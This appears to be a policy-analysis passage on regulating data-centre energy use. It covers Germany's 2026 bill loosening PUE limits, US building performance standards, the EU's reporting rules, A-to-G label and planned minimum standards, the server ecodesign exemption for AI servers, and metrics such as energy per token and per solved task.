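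The economics ministry published a draft on 9 April 2026. It raised both PUE limits for existing sites by 0.1 and the limit for new sites from 1.2 to 1.3, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). It also replaced measured PUE with design PUE for new sites. The cabinet dropped both changes for new sites before it adopted the bill on 24 June, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update*. New sites would still have to reach a measured PUE of 1.2, but would have four years to do so instead of two.

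| | 2023 act | April 2026 draft | June 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sites, from July 2027 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Existing sites, from July 2030 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Sites opening from July 2026 | 1.2, measured | 1.3, by design | 1.2, measured |
| Time for new sites to comply | 2 years | – | 4 years |
| 100% renewable electricity | 2027 | 2027 | 2030 |

The German federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), would loosen the PUE limits for existing data centres and raise the size threshold to 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. For an existing site with 10 megawatts of IT load that only just complies, each looser limit would allow another megawatt of overhead, or 7 to 8% more electricity for the same computing.

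The German government gives two reasons for changing the PUE limits. Older sites, especially those that run critical infrastructure, need backup equipment, and replacing their cooling quickly could cost more than the energy savings justify. New colocation sites need longer to meet the limit because their operators have little control over how soon the servers are busy. The second reason is sound, since part of a site's overhead is fixed and PUE is therefore higher when the servers are less busy. The first is plausible for some older sites, but the government raised the limit for all of them, and it gives no survey or calculation to support 1.6 or 1.4. Japan's energy agency, by contrast, surveyed recent sites before it chose 1.3.

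The limit of 1.6 looks undemanding. Japanese operators averaged 1.614 in fiscal 2024, without any binding limit on existing sites.

The bill changes the heat quotas more than the PUE limits. The percentages stay the same, but a new site is exempt if its operator shows, with a cost-benefit analysis, that it has no technically and economically reasonable way to connect to a heating network. The April draft had asked operators to consider networks within five kilometres. The German government argues that large AI data centres have to be built where the electricity grid has capacity, and that these places often lack a heating network. Gleiss Lutz expects the exemption to be one of the most important in practice.

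Another change lets a site fall short of its quota if it is connected to a heating network. The government's explanation refers to networks too small to take all the heat, but the clause mentions only the connection. An operator could therefore argue that a site connected to a large network complies even if it sends very little heat there. Heat that a data centre uses in its own offices would also count towards the quota, although offices need little of it.

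Jendrischik (2026), in *Abwärme Rechenzentren*, reports an estimate by the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research that the exemptions will waste 80 TWh of heat worth €5.8 billion by 2045. That is about 4 TWh a year, valued at roughly €73 per megawatt-hour. The exemptions cause a loss only where someone nearby would have bought the heat. Even under the 2023 act, a data-centre operator is exempt if the local heat network's operator does not accept an offer of heat at cost within six months.

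The Bundestag held the bill's first reading on 24 September 2026 and a committee hearing on 5 October. The bill was still pending in late October and appears not to have reached a final vote by early December. Until it passes, the 2023 act's limits remain law, as does its requirement for fully renewable electricity from January 2027.

### The dispute over the amendment

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital companies, objects mainly that the act's duties go far beyond what the EU requires. Its response to the April draft, *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), also argues that the duties contradict the governing parties' coalition agreement and that no other German industry faces such a strict rule on renewable electricity. Bitkom says any further regulation should be European and apply to all sectors.

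Bitkom is right about the law. The directive makes operators report their energy data but sets no PUE limit, so a government that kept strictly to the EU minimum would have to abolish Germany's limits. The bill does not go that far. The German Energy Agency (dena), a state-owned company, noted in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des „Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie“* that parts of the April draft's data-centre rules still exceeded the directive, but credited the draft with taking account of the different conditions at existing sites. Whether Germany's limits are worth keeping depends on what they save and what they cost, because exceeding the EU minimum is not in itself a fault.

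The association also warns that Germany will fall behind other countries without more data centres. When the cabinet adopted the bill, Bitkom (2026) welcomed it as a partial correction but complained that talks between ministries had made the efficiency rules worse. It probably objected because those talks had removed the design PUE and the limit of 1.3 for new sites. After the first reading, Bitkom (2026) again asked for more practical rules.

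Environmental and digital-rights groups want to keep the 2023 limits. Jens Gröger of the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, calls the act an important basis for saving energy in industry and data centres and for reducing Germany's dependence on imported energy (Gröger (2026), in *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie*). AlgorithmWatch (2026), which studies the social effects of automated systems, asked the ministry to restore the old PUE values and keep measuring new sites in operation. It succeeded for new sites but not for existing ones.

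AlgorithmWatch also defended the act's requirement that operators tell each customer how much energy that customer uses. The bill abolishes this duty to reduce bureaucracy. This seems inconsistent with the government's argument that colocation operators cannot control their tenants' servers. If tenants decide how efficient the servers are and how much they run, tenants most need the figures. The bill still requires tenants with at least 50 kilowatts of equipment to set up an energy or environmental management system, which should give large tenants some of the same information.

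LobbyControl sees the government's November 2025 announcement as a sign that the technology industry's main arguments had taken hold, since it repeated the industry's calls for less bureaucracy and for rules no stricter than the EU minimum. Burtscher (2026), in the netzpolitik.org guest article *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, also accuses the government of giving in to the technology giants, and notes that it had just agreed to work more closely with Nvidia. The shared wording makes influence likely but does not prove it. If Bitkom describes the coalition agreement correctly, the governing parties had already committed to the same policy. The industry also lost two of its biggest gains between April and June.

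Burtscher also complains that the government is relaxing efficiency rules when it should be limiting consumption. But the 2023 act never limited any data centre's consumption. Lowering the PUE of every existing site from 1.4 to 1.3 would save only 7% of their energy, which a year or two of growth could easily cancel. Two opposition parties proposed measures that come closer to limiting total consumption. The Greens want especially efficient data centres to get grid connections first, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne verlangen Umsetzung der EU-Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026). The Left's motion, listed in the Bundestag's *Anhörung zu Vorlagen zur Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), calls for an end to the "unplanned expansion" of data centres.

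### American building performance standards

American building codes mostly apply to construction and renovation, while building performance standards also cover buildings already in use. These standards require owners of large buildings to meet a numerical target by a set date, and the targets usually tighten every few years. Washington, D.C., passed the first citywide standard in 2018, and New York City, St. Louis, Boston, Denver and several states followed.

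Regulators usually set these targets by comparing similar buildings. St. Louis sets its target for each type of building so that at least 65% of local buildings of that type have to improve. Washington, D.C., sets its standard no lower than the local median. These rules resemble Japan's, which use the best data-centre operators as a benchmark, but they are less strict because owners only have to match a reasonably good building rather than one of the best.

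Some US building performance standards set penalties that grow with the size of the violation. New York City charges $268 a year for each tonne of carbon dioxide above a building's limit, so an owner who exceeds it by 10,000 tonnes owes $2.68 million a year. For a large data centre, such a penalty would be a much stronger incentive than Germany's maximum fine of €100,000.

Of 16 US jurisdictions with building performance standards, seven cover data centres, eight do not mention them, and St. Louis exempts them. In those eight, a data centre may still have to comply as a large commercial building, under a target that officials calculated for another type of building. Northern Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster of data centres, has no building performance standard.

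### Energy per square foot and custom targets

Most of these standards measure energy use intensity, which is a building's annual energy use divided by its floor area. This works fairly well for offices because a larger office usually holds more people and needs more heating and light. A data centre's energy use depends on how many servers it has and how heavily they are used, and floor area is a poor measure of either.

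Suppose a 100,000-square-foot office uses 15 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year. A data centre of the same size that draws a constant 13 megawatts uses 1,139 kilowatt-hours per square foot, or 76 times as much. No improvement to the cooling could bring it close to the office's figure.

A separate target for data centres would not solve the problem, because they differ too much from each other. Racks of AI servers draw many times more power than ordinary racks in the same floor space. The operator of the 13-megawatt site could also halve its per-square-foot figure by adding 100,000 square feet of empty building, which would save no electricity. Carmakers can similarly exploit Japan's weight-based fuel-economy rules by making cars heavier, but adding floor area to a warehouse is even easier.

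Unlike PUE, energy per square foot improves when servers become more efficient. When better servers cut the site's load from 13 to 10.8 megawatts, its energy use falls from 1,139 to 946 kilowatt-hours per square foot. But the metric also improves when the building is partly empty. If the same building held only 5 megawatts of servers, it would use 657 kilowatt-hours per square foot and appear far more efficient than when full, although it would use more overhead energy for each unit of computing.

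A small server room can make an ordinary office building miss its energy target, however good the windows and boilers are. If a server room that draws half a megawatt takes up 5,000 square feet of the 100,000-square-foot office, the building's average rises from 15 to 58 kilowatt-hours per square foot. A regulator needs a separate meter on the server room to treat such a building fairly.

Custom targets are one way to avoid these problems. The owner of an unusual building applies for a separate target, which officials generally base on the building's past energy use. The target is typically a percentage cut from a baseline year. Washington, D.C., for instance, lets owners of many kinds of building comply by cutting energy use per square foot by 20%.

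A percentage cut suits a building whose use is stable, but a data centre draws more power as customers add servers. Suppose a site's servers draw 5 megawatts in its baseline year and the whole site draws 7.5 megawatts. A 20% cut gives a target of 6 megawatts. If customers then bring the servers to 8 megawatts, the operator cannot comply even if cooling and other overhead use no power. An operator that expects this growth has a reason to wait until the building is full before accepting a baseline. An operator that has already made its site efficient also has less left to cut than a wasteful competitor.

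Officials could adjust the target for growth in the IT load. In the baseline year, the site used 1.5 megawatts for each megawatt of servers, so a 20% cut would allow it 1.2. With 8 megawatts of servers, its target would be 9.6 megawatts. But this is the same as a PUE limit of 1.2, which would again penalize an operator for installing more efficient servers.

Washington State offers a route that depends less on a ratio. An owner who cannot meet the standard target can have an auditor inspect the building and then make the improvements that pay for themselves. If the audit includes the servers, replacing them can count as a saving even if the PUE does not improve. But the result depends on the auditor's assumptions about prices and equipment life, and tenants may not let a landlord's auditor near their machines. A site that has made every worthwhile improvement can still use more electricity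 as its customers add servers.

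## The European Union's data-centre labels and planned minimum standards

The European Union is collecting data before it proposes standards, whereas the German government proposed looser PUE limits without publishing a survey to support them. Since 2024 the EU has gathered energy figures from large data centres, and from August 2027 it plans to grade each of them from A to G. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, also intends to propose minimum performance standards in 2027. The reporting, grades and standards all rely on the same few ratios, and none of them limits how much electricity a site may use.

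### What operators have to report

The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires member states to make data centres publish information about their energy performance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. A delegated regulation is a law that the Commission writes under powers granted by an earlier law. This one covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Operators had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024 and now file by 15 May each year, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026).

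Operators report yearly totals for energy, water, reused heat and renewable power, which give four ratios:

- PUE.
- Water usage effectiveness (WUE): litres of water used per kilowatt-hour that reaches the computing equipment.
- Energy reuse factor: the share of the site's energy that someone else reuses as heat.
- Renewable energy factor: the share that comes from renewable sources.

In July 2025, the European Commission published an analysis of the first reports. *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) cites the analysis as finding an average PUE of about 1.36 and an average WUE of 0.58. At those averages, a site whose computing equipment draws a constant 10 megawatts uses about 119,000 megawatt-hours of energy and 51,000 cubic metres of water a year. Sites above 10 megawatts had a better average PUE of 1.21.

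These averages may overstate the industry's efficiency, because many operators do not report and efficient sites may be more willing to. About 770 sites must report, but a Commission official told reporters that only half did so in 2026, according to *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026). If the half that reported had an average PUE of 1.36 and the other half, with the same IT load, averaged 1.6, the true average would be 1.48. Many of the non-reporting sites would then exceed a limit that looks lenient on the reported data.

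The public cannot check individual sites. Under the directive, operators must publish their own figures, except for trade secrets, but the Commission's database shows only aggregates. The 2024 regulation also requires the Commission and national governments to keep each site's figures confidential. Onitiu and colleagues cite a *Guardian* article from April 2026 reporting that US technology companies had successfully lobbied for secrecy. Journalists have since asked the Commission whether it ever analysed the legality of the confidentiality clause, given that EU law requires it to weigh business secrets against the public interest in environmental information.

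The *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) from DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association of technology companies, calls for a careful balance between transparency and business confidentiality. A competitor could use a site's electricity consumption to estimate how much computing it does, so some secrecy is easy to justify. But this risk is a weak reason to hide PUE, which does not show how large or busy a site is. Japan will soon require operators to publish PUE for their newer sites.

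The industry is also divided over secrecy. Uptime Intelligence, the research arm of the Uptime Institute, considers it unfair that operators that report in full face public scrutiny while others avoid it by withholding data as confidential.

### The A-to-G label

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission put forward a second regulation, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). Every data centre that has to report would get a label like the one on a refrigerator. The label's classes first appeared in a March draft, the Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), and a July draft kept them.

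| Class | PUE | WUE (litres per kilowatt-hour) |
|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | up to 0.1 |
| B | over 1.15, up to 1.25 | over 0.1, up to 0.2 |
| C | over 1.25, up to 1.35 | over 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| D | over 1.35, up to 1.5 | over 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | over 1.5, up to 1.7 | over 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | over 1.7, up to 1.9 | over 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | over 1.9 | over 1.0 |

The annexes set these boundaries as fixed numbers. A site with the average reported PUE of 1.36 just misses class C, while one with the 1.21 average for large sites is in class B. Japan's Top Runner targets become stricter when the best products improve, but the EU's classes stay the same until the Commission changes them. Operators can therefore plan for a class years ahead, though the label will be less useful for comparing sites if most eventually reach A or B.

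Because the class boundaries are fixed, a small difference in measurement can also change a site's class. The July draft moved the point at which operators measure IT load from the power distribution unit, which feeds a group of racks, to the rack itself. This should worsen PUE values, because losses in the cables between the unit and the rack no longer count as IT load, although the law firm Linklaters expects it to improve them (*Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, 2026). If a site draws 12.5 megawatts and the distribution units supply 10, its PUE is 1.25, which puts it in class B. If only 9.9 megawatts reach the racks, measuring there gives a PUE of 1.26, which puts the same site in class C.

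The label assigns a class only to power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE). In the March draft, it also gives the site's size category, its opening date, its sources of renewable power, whether it helps to stabilise the grid and whether it is ready to supply waste heat. It includes "cooling degree days", a measure of how much hot weather the site had, but omits the site's total electricity and water consumption.

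The EU database will produce the first labels by 15 August 2027. Each label will be public and valid for a year. Smaller sites and those still under construction may volunteer for one, and sites that support defence and civil protection are exempt. A poor class carries no penalty, but the law firm Linklaters expects the label to influence government purchasing and access to green finance.

### Nuclear power and green certificates

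The Commission had planned to present the label on 3 June but postponed it because of a dispute over nuclear power, according to *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (Giordano and Pollet, 2026). The March draft recognised only renewable energy. The July draft added a "low-emission energy factor", shown separately on the label, that includes nuclear power.

CCIA, another technology trade association, criticises the new factor in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026) for excluding geothermal energy, clean hydrogen and electricity from batteries. Agence Europe had reported in July, in *Sustainability of data centres*, that geothermal might count. Leaving out batteries is reasonable, because a battery only returns electricity that another source generated.

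The July draft also loosened the rules for guarantees of origin, which certify that a megawatt-hour of renewable electricity entered the grid. A data centre can buy these certificates separately from its power. In March the Commission had proposed that, wherever sufficiently detailed certificates were available, the renewable plant must generate in the same 15-minute periods in which the data centre consumes electricity. The plant also had to be in the same "bidding zone", an area with a single wholesale price, and be no more than ten years old.

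Under the July draft, the main indicator does not require electricity generation to match the site's consumption in time, and it accepts certificates from any connected bidding zone. A second indicator keeps the conditions on timing and new plants. A site that runs at a constant 10 megawatts and buys solar certificates for all 87,600 megawatt-hours it uses in a year would score 100% on the main indicator. If the solar plants generate during only half of the hours in the year, the site would score at most 50% on the second.

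Mereu calls this a loophole, and Germany's renewable-electricity rule has the same one. The separate indicator partly closes it for anyone who reads the whole label. The loophole would matter more if a binding standard used the looser indicator.

A delegated regulation becomes law unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. They had two months to object, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), and the directive allows a two-month extension. The first period ended around 21 November. Neither appears to have announced an objection by early December, but with an extension, either could still object until late January 2027.

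### Climate and water

CCIA objects that the label applies the same classes in Finland and southern Spain. Every label will come with a document explaining how weather affects PUE, but the document will not change a site's class.

How strong this objection is depends on what the label is for. A site in Spain uses more electricity for cooling than an identical one in Finland, and a company deciding where to build should know that. A uniform scale is misleading only if it is read as a judgement of the engineers. *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), published by the Commission's ManagEnergy, lists as one aim helping people compare data centres in the same region, where the climate is similar. The objection is stronger against a binding limit, because a well-built site in a hot place might fail it.

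CCIA's other main objection concerns water. Because evaporative cooling saves electricity but uses water, an operator can often improve one class only by worsening the other. Suppose a site with 10 megawatts of IT load can choose between two cooling systems:

| | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.15 (class A) | 1.30 (class C) |
| WUE | 0.90 (class F) | 0.05 (class A) |
| Energy per year | 100,740 MWh | 113,880 MWh |
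| Water per year | 78,840 m³ | 4,380 m³ |

In this example, evaporation saves 13,140 megawatt-hours a year but uses about 74,000 cubic metres of water. That may be worthwhile beside a large northern river but not in a dry part of Spain. The label shows both classes and leaves the choice to the operator, so CCIA exaggerates when it calls the scheme a zero-sum game that pushes companies towards higher emissions. Binding limits on both ratios would restrict the choice much more.

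### The planned minimum standards

The Commission opened a public consultation on minimum standards on the same day that it proposed the label. The consultation closes on 14 December 2026. Mereu reports these levels under discussion:

| Measure | Applies to | Level |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | Existing sites, by 2030 | Below 1.5 |
| PUE | New sites, by design | Below 1.3 |
| PUE | New sites, within three years of operation | Below 1.4 |
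| WUE | Data centres, by 2030 | At most 0.4 |
| Renewable energy factor | Data centres, by 2030 | 100% |

The planned PUE limit for existing sites falls at the boundary between label classes D and E, so it would in effect ban classes E, F and G. A regulator can use the label first to show which sites are worst and later to exclude them. Top Runner takes the opposite approach and starts from the best product on the market.

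The PUE limit of 1.5 for existing sites would require no change at the average site, which has a PUE of 1.36. A site that had to lower its PUE from 1.7 to 1.5 would save 12% of its energy. The limit is also looser than the one in the weakened German bill, which would require existing sites to reach 1.4 by July 2030. The water limit is more demanding, since a site with the average reported WUE of 0.58 would have to cut its water use by 31%.

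Setting limits on both design PUE and measured PUE for new sites avoids some of the problems of using either alone. The 0.1 gap between the two limits allows for some difference between the engineers' estimate and the PUE in normal operation.

These numbers would take some time to become law. Mereu expects the standards to bind from the second quarter of 2027, but according to ManagEnergy that is when the Commission plans to propose the legislation. Unlike a delegated regulation, a legislative proposal needs the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, which often takes more than a year.

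The evidence may also arrive late. The European Commission's *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres* describes a supporting study by a group of consultancies led by Viegand Maagøe, a Danish firm. They are analysing the first two rounds of reports and consulting governments and industry to find limits that are technically feasible and economically proportionate. The study began at the end of January 2026 and runs for about 24 months, so it would finish more than half a year after the proposal. Unless the consultants deliver their main findings early, the Commission would have to propose limits before it had them.

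DIGITALEUROPE opposes minimum standards for now because there have been too few rounds of reporting. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, a group of over 120 operators and associations, calls the data "incomplete, inconsistent and in places simply wrong", according to the energy-industry publication Enlit, and wants more time. Alsop (2026) reports in *Beware unintended consequences* that the Pact supports a rating scheme in principle but thinks the Commission has not clearly heard its advice.

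The data are probably poor, but they come from operators, and half of the operators that should have reported this year did not. If the Commission waited for complete data, companies could delay the standards indefinitely by not reporting. The Commission could enforce the reporting duty first, or begin with a limit so lenient that errors in the data hardly matter. A PUE limit of 1.5 for existing sites comes fairly close to that.

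### Efficiency and a tripling of capacity

The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity in the next five to seven years, partly to depend less on foreign technology, according to InfoEUROPA's *Mejora de la eficiencia energética y la sostenibilidad* (2026). Capacity was 12 gigawatts in 2025, and The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) reports that it is expected to reach 28 gigawatts by 2030. Data centres in the EU used 68 TWh of electricity in 2024, and Mereu gives a projection of 114 TWh for 2030.

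Lower PUEs cannot offset growth on that scale. If the reported average of 1.36 holds for all EU data centres, their IT equipment used 50 of the 68 TWh, and cooling and other overhead used 18. Eliminating the overhead would save 18 TWh, but the projected growth is 46 TWh. If the IT equipment's energy use tripled to 150 TWh, the total would be 204 TWh at the same average PUE and 180 TWh if the average fell to 1.2.

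Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for the Green Deal, said that tripling capacity must not mean tripling the pressure on grids, water and energy bills. In this example, electricity use would still grow to 2.6 times its 2024 level. More efficient servers could reduce that, but neither the label nor the proposed limits cover servers. Sites could also ease the pressure on the grid by cutting their demand when power is short, even if they used almost as much electricity over the year. The label records whether a site supports the grid in this way but does not grade that support.

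In late November, Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported on a leaked draft of a voluntary agreement to speed up data-centre construction. The agreement would not replace the minimum standards, but until those become law, the EU will be encouraging construction while it has few binding efficiency rules of its own.

### The "efficiency paradox"

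Onitiu and colleagues, who work at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany and the Oxford Internet Institute, think the EU's ratios encourage growth as well as failing to limit it. They call this the efficiency paradox. Their argument has four steps:

1. Operators can save energy with techniques such as batching, in which chips process many requests together. The savings shrink as operators use up the easy improvements, and cheaper AI attracts more use.
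2. These savings don't improve PUE or WUE, because both ratios divide by the energy that the computing equipment uses.
3. An operator that wants better scores must therefore overhaul its cooling, which in practice means refitting the site for more chips and hotter racks.
4. Operators can thus keep expanding while their scores stay the same or improve, and local people bear the cost in strained grids and scarcer water.

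The second step is right, and scores can indeed improve while consumption grows. When the German example site doubled its IT load, its PUE fell from 1.30 to 1.20. Under the EU's draft classes, the site would move from C to B while using 85% more electricity.

The third step is the weak one. An operator can replace its cooling system without adding chips. Expansion also doesn't always improve the score, since a second identical building doubles a company's consumption and leaves its average PUE unchanged. Growth lowers PUE only where it spreads a fixed overhead over more servers. Even then, the German site would use another 11 megawatts, which at €150 per megawatt-hour costs about €14 million a year, excluding the servers. A company is unlikely to spend that much for a better grade on a label, and demand for AI explains the expansion far better.

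In the reported data, sites above 10 megawatts average 1.21, which fits the claim that size helps. But large sites are probably also newer, and specialist companies run many of them, so the difference does not show that growth itself improved their scores. The paper presents its chart of the paradox as an illustration and says that no open data show data centres becoming less efficient overall. It also cites Aragón in Spain, where companies have rolled out 24 large data centres and the regional government has had to support farmers whose crops were dying. This example shows why water use matters there, but drought caused the farmers' losses, and the paper does not show how much the data centres added to the shortage.

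The argument therefore establishes that ratios allow growth and can make it look good, but not that they cause it. This is still enough to support most of the paper's three proposals:

- Operators should reveal the trade-offs between PUE and WUE behind an efficiency improvement. The draft label does this in part by showing both classes, but the explanation of the trade-off is the same for every site.
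- The EU should judge improvements against a common baseline that reflects real environmental gains and local water stress. The draft rates a litre of fresh water equally in Finland and in Aragón, and only the explanatory document mentions water stress.
- Regulators should track over time whether efficiency gains are shrinking and whether growth is cancelling them. Annual reports make this possible for the Commission, but the public would see only a sequence of letters.

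Showing each site's total electricity and water use beside its classes on the label would achieve much of the third proposal. Anyone could then see when a site moved from C to B while nearly doubling its consumption. Operators already report both totals, so the main obstacle is confidentiality.

### The missing servers

Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the label for ignoring the efficiency of computing equipment. DIGITALEUROPE also wants ratings to cover both the building and the equipment. The equipment uses almost three quarters of a data centre's energy, based on the averages operators reported. According to Linklaters, the Commission will consider adding equipment indicators, independent audits and a single combined score when it reviews the label by the end of 2028.

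In colocation centres, a landlord's grade on such indicators would depend on servers that its tenants own and control. The EU could grade tenants separately, much as Japan now includes them in its PUE benchmark. To do so fairly, officials would need to know how much useful work each tenant's servers do per unit of electricity.

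## Measuring energy per unit of AI work

A fuel-economy rule for AI would need a unit of useful work, comparable to the mile, that regulators can count and companies cannot easily redefine. PUE does not provide one. Engineers have proposed units at three levels, and the choice of level affects which company a law could hold responsible.

| Level | What the test measures | Who controls the result | What a law could do with it |
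|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Standard computing operations per watt | Server maker | Ban the sale of inefficient servers |
| AI system | Energy to run a fixed AI task on given hardware | Chipmaker, server maker and software engineers | Label AI hardware or set a minimum for it |
| Model | Energy per token, request or solved task | Model developer and whoever runs the model | Require disclosure or a rating |

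Limits on servers are the easiest to enforce, because a manufacturer sells many copies of one product and can test it before sale. But a server's score doesn't predict how many tokens a model will generate on it. Model-level measures come closer to what users want, but their units are harder to define.

### The SERT test and the EU's limits for servers

The usual test for servers is the Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT), from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, an industry group. It runs eleven small programs that exercise the processor, memory and storage at several levels of load, and records the work done and the power drawn. Japan's first computer standard used theoretical speed rather than measured work.

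Each of the three parts gets an efficiency score, which is its performance relative to a reference server divided by the power drawn. The EU's method combines them into one number:

**server efficiency = processor score^0.65 × memory score^0.30 × storage score^0.05**

A server that scores 12 for its processor, 8 for memory and 5 for storage has an overall efficiency of 10.2. The processor score has the most weight, so very efficient storage can do little to offset an inefficient processor.

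*Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/424* has required servers to meet a minimum efficiency since March 2020: 9.0 for a server with one processor socket, 9.5 for one with two, and 8.0 for servers that share an enclosure. This is a minimum performance standard in the full sense, since manufacturers may not sell servers in the EU that fail to meet it.

The regulation also limits the power a server draws while it is switched on but idle. A server with two sockets gets a basic allowance of 38 watts, plus more for a faster processor and extra parts. One with a processor performance score of 20, 256 gigabytes of memory, two drives and a backup power supply has an idle limit of 38 + 7 × 20 + 0.18 × 252 + 2 × 5 + 10, or about 243 watts.

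The idle limit is therefore an attribute-based standard. Every extra 100 gigabytes of memory raises it by 18 watts, whether or not the customer needs the memory. Manufacturers have less to gain from adding memory than Japanese carmakers gained from adding weight, because memory is expensive and draws power when idle.

DIGITALEUROPE (2018) objected that the draft regulation would penalise newer, more efficient servers. An idle limit can do this because one powerful server may draw more power when idle than each of the three old ones it replaces. The allowance for processor performance reduces the problem, but it depends on officials choosing the right number of watts per unit of performance.

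The Commission expected the server limits to save 2.4 TWh a year directly by 2030, about 5% of the 48 TWh it expected servers to use. It added a further saving of 3.7 TWh from cooling and other overhead, which looks too high. It forecast 27 TWh of overhead for the 48 TWh used by servers, and at that ratio the further saving would be only about 1.4 TWh.

### The exemption for AI servers

The limits on idle power and efficiency do not apply to most AI servers. The regulation exempts "high performance computing" servers, which it defines as clusters of machines with fast connections, designed for highly parallel work or for "deep learning artificial intelligence applications". It also exempts servers with an accelerator, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), built into the motherboard or the processor package.

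An ordinary server with a GPU on a plug-in card does not qualify for either exemption. But SERT tests processors, memory and storage, so the server's score doesn't reflect the GPU's AI work.

AI servers sold in Europe must still meet the regulation's separate rules on power supplies, though their chips can be of any efficiency. Since January 2023, the most common type of power supply has had to deliver at least 96% of the electricity it draws at half load.

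The exemption made some sense in 2019, when AI accounted for a small share of servers and no suitable test existed. The Commission was supposed to review the regulation by 2022, according to iTeh Standards, a publisher of technical standards. In February 2025 the Commission circulated a new draft for a meeting with governments and industry that March, according to Compliance & Risks' *Exploring the Future of Circular Economy Eco-design Requirements* (2025). That appears to be the latest public step. The European Commission's *Servers and data storage products* describes the regulation as under review. The EU's transitional rules gave the Commission until the end of 2026 to finish such revisions under the old ecodesign law.

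ECOS (2024), an environmental group that works on technical standards, suggested that the regulation keep within its scope products that SERT could not yet test, and require a review as soon as a test was ready. The same clause could cover AI accelerators, for which a suitable kind of test already exists.

### MLPerf Power and fixed AI tasks

MLPerf is a set of standard AI tasks that hardware companies use to compare the speed of their systems. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes how more than 20 organisations extended it to measure energy use. A company runs a specified model on a specified set of inputs and must reach a set accuracy, so it cannot save energy by giving worse answers. For smaller systems, an approved meter records the power drawn at the wall. If a system draws an average of 10 kilowatts for ten minutes and answers 20,000 questions, it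 uses 1,667 watt-hours, or 0.083 watt-hours per question.

The largest training systems have more than 10,000 chips, too many to measure with ordinary power meters, so their operators combine readings from sensors inside the computers with estimates for the network switches. Outsiders may find these estimates hard to check because cloud companies are often reluctant to reveal how they connect their machines.

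MLPerf Power counts the fans inside servers but not the building's pumps and chillers, so a liquid-cooled system can look better than it is.

A regulator would also have to set a time limit for the test task. In one comparison of systems training Meta's language model Llama 2 70B, a 64-fold increase in the number of chips came with a 93% drop in training time, but energy use was 3.8 times as high. If a legal test measured only energy, a manufacturer could enter a small, slow configuration that few customers would buy.

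A test like this could support a minimum standard for AI hardware if it set a fixed speed and included cooling. The EU could then close the gap in its server regulation, which already applies to equipment that companies put into service as well as equipment they sell. MLPerf is voluntary, and companies choose which systems to enter. An independent body would also need to control its task list before it became law, because many of the people who wrote the method work for companies that sell the hardware.

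Such a standard would reduce the energy used per calculation but would not affect how many calculations a model needs. Model developers and users determine that number.

### Tokens, requests and solved tasks

Energy per token is the simplest measure for a model, because an operator only has to divide the energy its servers use by the number of tokens they process. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) lists it among the main metrics for running AI.

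However, some tokens take much more energy than others. According to an analysis in *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, writing a million tokens takes 1,950 watt-hours, reading a million new ones takes 390, and rereading a million from stored results takes 39. An agent that rereads a long document at every step would therefore lower its average energy per token while raising its total energy use. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same page may be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,200 for another.

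Energy per request accounts for the length of the answer, which users care about more than the energy used per token. But requests range from a greeting to an afternoon of programming, and a single request to an agent can trigger dozens of calls to the model.

Energy per solved task comes closest to the mile:

**energy per solved task = energy per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed**

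Suppose two models work on the same mathematics problems. Model A uses a quarter as much energy per token as model B but writes ten times as many tokens.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per token | 1 joule | 4 joules |
| Tokens per attempt | 5,000 | 500 |
| Energy per attempt | 5,000 joules (1.39 Wh) | 2,000 joules (0.56 Wh) |
| Attempts that succeed | 90% | 30% |
| Energy per solved problem | 5,556 joules (1.54 Wh) | 6,667 joules (1.85 Wh) |

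Model A is four times as efficient as model B per token, but it uses two and a half times as much energy per attempt. If both models always succeeded, B would use less energy per solved problem. At the success rates in the table, A uses less, because B needs more than three attempts on average to solve a problem.

The last row assumes that a failed attempt is easy to spot and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. Both assumptions are roughly true for software that has to pass a test, but less so for a hard proof, because a weak model may fail every time. For an essay or advice, there may be no agreed way to decide whether the model succeeded.

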